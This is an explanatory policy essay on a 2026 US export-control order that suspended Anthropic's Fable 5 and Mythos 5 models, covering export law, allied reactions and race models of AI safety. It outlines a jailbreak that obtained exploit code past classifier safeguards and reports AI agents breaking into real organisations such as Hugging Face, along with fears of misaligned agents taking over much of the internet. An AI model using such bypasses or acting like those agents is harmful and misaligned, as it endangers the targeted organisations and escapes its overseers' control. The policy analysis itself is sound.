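The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Its main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story. That covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 pm.

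In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had also spoken to Anthropic about a jailbreak. The two concerns are compatible, but other explanations circulated. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised that issue.

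In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick said Commerce would no longer require a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic. Fable stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether Fable returned on 30 June or 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that users regained access to Fable on 1 July.

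### What Amazon's researchers found

The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable identified several weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. At least eight models, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials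 involved later considered the document misleading.

Fable's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, so some jailbreaks only get help with requests that were never very dangerous. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities, and said nobody had found one for Fable. It put Amazon's technique in the mildest category. Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing those models couldn't also provide, but it can't show how much a skilled attacker could have obtained by developing the same technique.

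Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, repeated attempts would resemble one another and might attract attention, and Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more ordinary coding and debugging requests.

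### Whether using a hosted model is an export

An is-informed letter binds the company at once, without public comment and often before BIS writes a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce had used this kind of letter before, but never so broadly. Earlier letters had mostly concerned chips or chipmaking equipment for particular customers in China. Just Security wrote before the text was public, and guessed that Commerce was relying on its powers over weapons of mass destruction. The letter instead cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China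 and Russia, and a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Commerce had never used either to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule doesn't settle what a company shows someone who only types a question into a model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control.

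| What Commerce might control | How well export law fits | Who would lose access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who handle them, but no ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who get such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Poorly | Every foreign user |

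The letter targeted the third, despite BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. Companies had relied on the same advice for remote use of software, provided no technology or source code changed hands. The weights stay on servers in the United States, and the user receives only text. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, according to Harvard Law Review. The rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

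Commerce's best answer is that foreign users could distil the model. But distillation takes many exchanges with the model, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use far more easily than a ban that stops a Canadian lawyer from asking a single question.

Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority for the order is plausible but the facts are unclear. He argues that a ban on all foreign access makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. He wants Congress to set a standard and a process.

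No court has ruled on the question, so Commerce can make the same claim about the next model. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented it. The offshore computing rule of November does not settle the question either, because it covers chips and not models.

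### The government's best case

Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, and Fable was the same class of model with filters added. If the filters failed, hundreds of millions of people would have access to what Anthropic calls the most effective model for finding and exploiting flaws. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

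Hoefer, a government relations strategist, thinks the argument for acting early is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. A company that switches off a hosted model cannot undo the break-ins attackers have already carried out with it.

The government also had no clear, ready-to-use power to stop the release for everyone, according to Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes mainly from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop.

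These arguments support a pause of a few days for independent experts to check Amazon's claim, but they give less support to an 18-day ban. By the first evening, Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed to be Amazon's, and outside experts were soon disputing the report's importance.

### Objections to the order

CAISI could already test what a model can do, but there is no published rule for which results should lead to which restrictions. Hoefer describes two rules Commerce might have had in mind. The first would restrict a model only if it gave adversaries something they could not get elsewhere. The second would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else was available. Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 is a good defence under the first rule but almost irrelevant under the second. The second is easier to apply, since officials wouldn't have to know what every other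 model can do, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

An administration official told Axios that the threshold was Mythos's level of ability. That resembles the second rule, but Commerce did not say how it measured that ability. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking for the standard, the evidence and the results for comparable models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the Export Control Reform Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

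Kessler told his own hearing that the decision was based on the government's evaluation and not on "a phone call", and said that CAISI makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that Commerce treated as inadequate, though they may have reached this view only after the letter. A published assessment would show which account is right.

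In an open letter, about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order, saying it took the best models away from defenders. They also wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". These claims partly conflict, since defenders lose little if other models do the job as well. The experts' objection is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable, because Glasswing members had Mythos 5 for security work that Fable refuses.

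The order also made no exception for allies, and it restricted access by nationality rather than by what a person might do with the models. Christakis points out that it did not restrict an American cybercriminal but denied the models to a French or British specialist who protects a hospital. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, noted that BIS, which stopped Fable, was also allowing sales of advanced chips to China for a share of the proceeds, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

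Some critics suspected that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns" were driving it, CyberScoop reported. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled the Pentagon's label unlawful and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Her ruling makes the suspicion more reasonable, but it concerned a different decision by a different department. The treatment of OpenAI weakens the suspicion, because that company had no comparable feud with the administration and still had to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks after the June order.

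### Whether the order was a weapon against Europe

European politicians quickly called the shutdown a kill switch. Jordan Bardella, on the French nationalist right, urged support for the French developer Mistral. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it, but Carns was right that a foreign government controlled access to it.

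Christakis, who had criticised the order himself, argues that it was not aimed at Europe. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When Anthropic refused, officials used the fastest power they had, which applies only to foreigners. They seemed content when Anthropic shut Americans out too. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although that seems to have had more to do with the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

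Christakis's argument is convincing for the decision of 12 June. It fits the following weeks less well, because the organisations that got Mythos back on 26 June were American, and partners abroad had to wait. A government can put its own country's defenders first without meaning to harm Europe, but an ally's hospital is equally exposed whether or not the harm is intended. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real. He also warns Europeans against thinking they are better off without such models, since their banks and hospitals need them to find flaws before attackers do.

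Anthropic shut out Americans as well as foreigners because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If developers build such a check, a similar order could cut off only foreign users.

### Who got access afterwards

Some partners still lacked access to Mythos 5 after the government lifted the controls. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the broader group of domestic and international Glasswing partners. It had earlier promised Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. These are probably the same organisations that nominally expanded the programme from about 50 members to 200 in early June, so in July Anthropic was resuming an earlier expansion. A European Commission spokesman told Axios that the Commission was still asking for Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Foreign access to Mythos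 thus depended on informal talks between Anthropic and the US government, and applicants could neither request a licence nor challenge a refusal.

OpenAI had received no public order, but it restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It called the restriction a "short-term step" before a wider release in the following weeks. The order against Anthropic probably made such requests harder to refuse. Kessler said in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

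Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for their research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which scores four things:

- how much ability the user gains over existing tools,
- how many kinds of attack the technique works for,
- how much effort it takes to turn the result into an attack,
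- how easily others could find the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first. A shared scale might have helped officials in June, but each company drafting it would want its own products to score low.

### Whether Anthropic lost customers

The order caused damage while it lasted. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). No court tested the claim, and the company ended its suit when the models came back.

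There is much less evidence of lasting losses. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, James Lewis writes that European and Asian customers "now look to other, less erratic sources" and that the damage to American brands will be hard to repair, but he gives no figures. Proving lasting losses would require data on cancelled contracts or on foreign customers' spending before and after June, compared with the trend at other developers. Speeches about sovereignty are weaker evidence, since politicians can demand independence while their own agencies keep buying American services.

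The timing of rival products doesn't settle the question either, because Moonshot must have been developing Kimi K3 well before the order, though it announced the model in July. Lewis says China has announced two or three programs with "Mythos-like effects" in finding vulnerabilities, but the British and American tests of Kimi K3 give reason to doubt that China's best public models have such effects. A customer who left Anthropic for a Chinese model in July would have gained a more secure supply but lost a good deal of ability, at least in cyberdefence.

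The harm may also appear later. Companies tend to change suppliers when contracts end, and a buyer who keeps Claude but prepares a fallback is not counted as a lost customer. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, expects some countries to choose their own or open-source models even if these are worse, but six months is too short to test that forecast.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

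The United States had tried something similar with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use whatever they liked. Companies such as Netscape therefore offered an American version of their browsers with 128-bit keys and an export version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all even then. The government dropped most of these limits around 2000.

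In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, cites encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment as cautionary examples because strict American controls on them encouraged buyers to go elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. Like Mythos, encryption also protects the people who use it, so a control that keeps it from adversaries leaves friends less safe.

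The comparison with encryption fails because the products reach users differently. Encryption was software that people could download and copy, and no government could recall a copy that had crossed the border. Frontier models such as Fable run as remote services, a difference that Reddie (2026) considers central in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The technology stays in one place while its abilities are available everywhere. This makes a ban far more effective than in the 1990s, but also far more disruptive, because it stops existing customers in the middle of their work, whereas an encryption control mainly prevented new sales.

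In the 1990s, foreign programmers could also write strong encryption themselves from published mathematics. Very few organisations can train a model like Mythos, so substitutes will take longer to appear. Open-weight models are more like that encryption because anyone can keep a copy, and a control on Anthropic's hosted models does not affect those copies.

The law differs too. According to Hoefer, the encryption disputes of that decade established that the government can control code as well as physical goods. But those disputes were about files that one person sent to another, so they offer little help in deciding whether a model's reply is an export.

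### Rasser's graduated remedies

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy organisation, thinks officials overreacted in June partly because they had no option between inaction and a total ban. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), he proposes that Congress create an independent agency built around CAISI and give it remedies that match the danger.

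| What the agency finds | What it could require |
| --- | --- |
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release with conditions, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a fix |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and a decision involving several agencies |

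The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. For a sudden threat, it would have 72 hours to check the specific claim, using results from the earlier review. It could then issue a temporary order, but it would have to publish unclassified findings and give a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review its orders, which would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. To limit the influence of companies and politicians, Rasser wants fixed terms for the agency's leaders, several competing evaluators and funding from Congress instead of industry fees.

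Under this system, the June case would probably have started with a check of Amazon's report over the weekend of 13 June. If the agency had agreed with Anthropic, it would have asked for a patch, which Anthropic eventually supplied, and Fable could have stayed online. If it had agreed with Sacks, a temporary order could have lasted longer than the actual 18 days. The proposal therefore guarantees reasons and a way to appeal, but not a shorter interruption. The outcome would depend largely on which row of the table the agency chose, and in June the two sides would have chosen rows at opposite ends.

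Rasser expects allies to benefit because American reviews would cover models they already use. He would have the countries in the international network of testing institutes first recognize each other's security evaluations, then adopt common test standards, and finally align export controls. But an American agency would still issue the emergency orders, and Rasser does not propose giving allies a vote on them or a guaranteed exemption.

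## Whether a larger lead makes development safer

Rasser's 30-day reviews would slow a developer down, as careful testing usually does. Advocates of a large American lead say it would provide the time for such testing. Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are level or close behind, developers in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent checks, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A leader with months to spare could use them for careful testing, or for something else.

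### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the usual mathematical version of this argument. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

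Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a level below s − D. The rival then compares two results:

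- If it cuts corners just enough to win, it gets almost s − D.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e).

Cutting corners pays if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore afford

s = D/e

or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
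| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

A larger lead and lower enmity both help make development safer. These percentages only illustrate the formula, and nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into a value of D.

The enmity in the formula, e, is the rival's, so if the United States leads, it depends on how Beijing views an American victory. Denying China chips may increase both this enmity and the American lead, D. Suppose export controls double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4. If they also raise China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.5, and if they raise it to 1, safety falls to 0.4. The controls make development safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity.

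Sharing the gains from AI would lower enmity between competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits with countries that join his coalition might also lower Beijing's enmity, though using AI to help dissidents, as he hopes to do, would raise it.

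### The nearest rival may be American

D is how far the leader is ahead of the second-placed team, whatever country that team is in. The model allows any number of teams, whereas politicians who describe a race between two countries leave out the competition among American companies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

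Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity. If rivals differ, the same reasoning limits the leader's safety level to the lowest ratio of lead to enmity (D/e) among them. Suppose an American company is 0.4 ahead of a Chinese rival whose enmity is 0.8, and 0.05 ahead of another American company whose enmity is 0.2. Its safety level could be 0.5 if it faced only the Chinese company, but the other American company limits it to 0.25. Doubling its lead over the Chinese company would not raise that limit.

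American companies might care so little about which of them wins that their rivalry does no harm. With an enmity of 0.05, the second American company in this example would not limit the leader's safety. But these companies compete for customers, staff and investors, so a company may care a lot about losing even if it trusts the winner not to misuse AI.

More teams usually mean more danger because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

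Knowing how capable each team is can also make a race more dangerous. In the same example, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent if two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, since no team discovers that a rival is close behind. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slow pace. The results are compatible because ignorance helps in a single race without an agreement, but companies that have agreed to go slowly need to see that their rivals are doing so.

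### What the model leaves out

In the model, a narrow win is worth as much as a wide one, so the leader uses its whole lead for safety work. A real company can instead use that time to win customers or get further ahead, which its investors may prefer, and a government can use it to build weapons. The formula therefore gives the most safety a leader can achieve and still win, and a real leader may choose less.

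The model also assumes that everyone knows how much danger each shortcut adds. People in a real race may underestimate the danger or knowingly accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Finally, a rival in the model gives up once it is far enough behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind instead chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. If governments behaved like this, a wider American lead could make American developers safer and Chinese ones more reckless. However, the experiment is weak evidence about governments because nobody in it could cause a real disaster.

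Chinese companies publish less about safety. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. They may have neglected this work because they were behind, or because Chinese regulators emphasize what models tell the public.

### Why companies paused in 2026

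Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change supports the claim that close races weaken safety, since a company that says it cares about safety made its caution depend on being ahead. But the competitor could be American, so if the leading American companies are only a few months apart, a longer lead over China would rarely satisfy the condition for pausing.

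OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer because they had seen their agents attack real organisations. Neither company had suddenly moved further ahead of China. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August the company announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding less severe incidents of its own.

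OpenAI also gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell. That probably made the decision easier, but the test results seem to have prompted it.

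The lead over China may still have mattered in these cases. The companies might not have paused if Chinese models had been just as good, and no American company has made a comparable pause without such a lead. The lead may have made the pauses tolerable, but it did not cause them, since American companies had been ahead for years without stopping.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and make the model behave more reliably. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January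 (Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*).

Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case in 2026 of a company spending time on safety without a new scandal to force it. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The delay was therefore much riskier for Anthropic's position at home than for the American position against China. Google did not wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

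Anthropic's delay counts against the idea that no company can slow down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described in July as a consensus among the people building AI. But Anthropic may have given up less than it seems. It held back the general release of some advanced models, yet it had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and was continuing smaller research projects. Outsiders also cannot check whether the company would have been ready to start in November. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's recently listed shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

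Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop more powerful ones, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to wait too. Part of this gap may reflect caution about an experiment, but the gap also suggests how much domestic competition reduces safety.

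### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison reports that they were worried about intense competitive pressure. A longer American lead would not relieve the pressure between their employers.

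In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei went further and argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. But he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, which limited how much he was willing to slow down.

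He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 researchers could study deception and cheating in real systems, and he believed an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk. But if American companies with a lead of six to 12 months paused development for a year while China kept up its previous pace, they would probably lose their whole lead. Chinese developers might also slow down, since they learn from American products and distil American models, but nobody knows by how much.

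Amodei proposed combining the slowdown with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are consistent if the controls slow China at least as much as the safety work slows American companies. The article also cites a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In that model, taking the danger more seriously makes the follower stop sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not. A lead looks more useful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, partly because every team in it already fears a disaster.

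The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within two days, but the American and Chinese governments were hostile. Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and the Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump's response is evidence against Anthropic's argument in May that a lead by itself makes governments readier to regulate. He was confident that the United States was well ahead, and although he accepted the voluntary White House accord, he opposed anything that would slow development.

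### How a leader can influence its rivals

Amodei also thinks that a leading company can improve safety by example, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

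The best recent example is access for outside evaluators. In September Anthropic promised to let independent testers work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Six researchers from METR, an independent group that tests AI models, have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic because Anthropic was a respected leader, or because the Hugging Face incident had damaged OpenAI's reputation.

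On 22 November Pachocki proposed that all developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor their models better. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. OpenAI published log perplexities of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, and it expects new and unpredictable abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, 0.70 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

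David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty score of 80. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens, its average is 0.80 per token. If the second uses 125, its average is 0.64, and it seems to have passed OpenAI's danger zone. Measuring uncertainty per character would remove this distortion, though companies would also have to use the same test text. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, which does not change its perplexity.

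Pachocki did not specify an initial limit or a date, and no other developer appears to have agreed. He accepted that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Publishing them could intensify an unregulated race, but an agreement on limits could not work without them.

### Rules that would turn a lead into time

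A binding rule for every American frontier company would remove much of the domestic problem. In the earlier example, the leading company could maintain a safety level of only 0.25 because its American rival was so close. If the law prevented both from cutting corners, the leader would be limited by its Chinese rival instead and could maintain 0.5. A longer lead over China would then allow more safety. Amodei wants government support because competition law restricts deals between rivals, which may prevent companies from making such an agreement themselves.

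Amodei's November proposal has most of the necessary parts. Companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and outside evaluators would check their work. Regulators could stop training or deployment if a model's abilities grew without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for these thresholds and would let a qualified agency such as CAISSI (formerly CAISI) set them. CAISSI could hardly supervise several of the world's richest companies on its present budget.

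Anthropic would gain from some versions of this law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the leading company decide how to slow the race. A limit on new models could protect the leader's position, especially if Anthropic helped to write it. That is a good reason to have an independent agency set the thresholds, but it doesn't justify leaving every company free to race. Others think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump could veto either measure.

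Even if a law bound every American company, they could slow down only by the length of their lead before Chinese developers caught up. If the leading company trained two much more capable models a year and lost the full 60 to 90 days each time, it would lose four to six months a year, which would use up a lead of six to 12 months in one to three years. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. The lead is therefore long enough to allow a short wait without China's agreement, but probably not the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, unless the controls slow China much more than they have so far or Beijing accepts similar limits that inspectors can verify.
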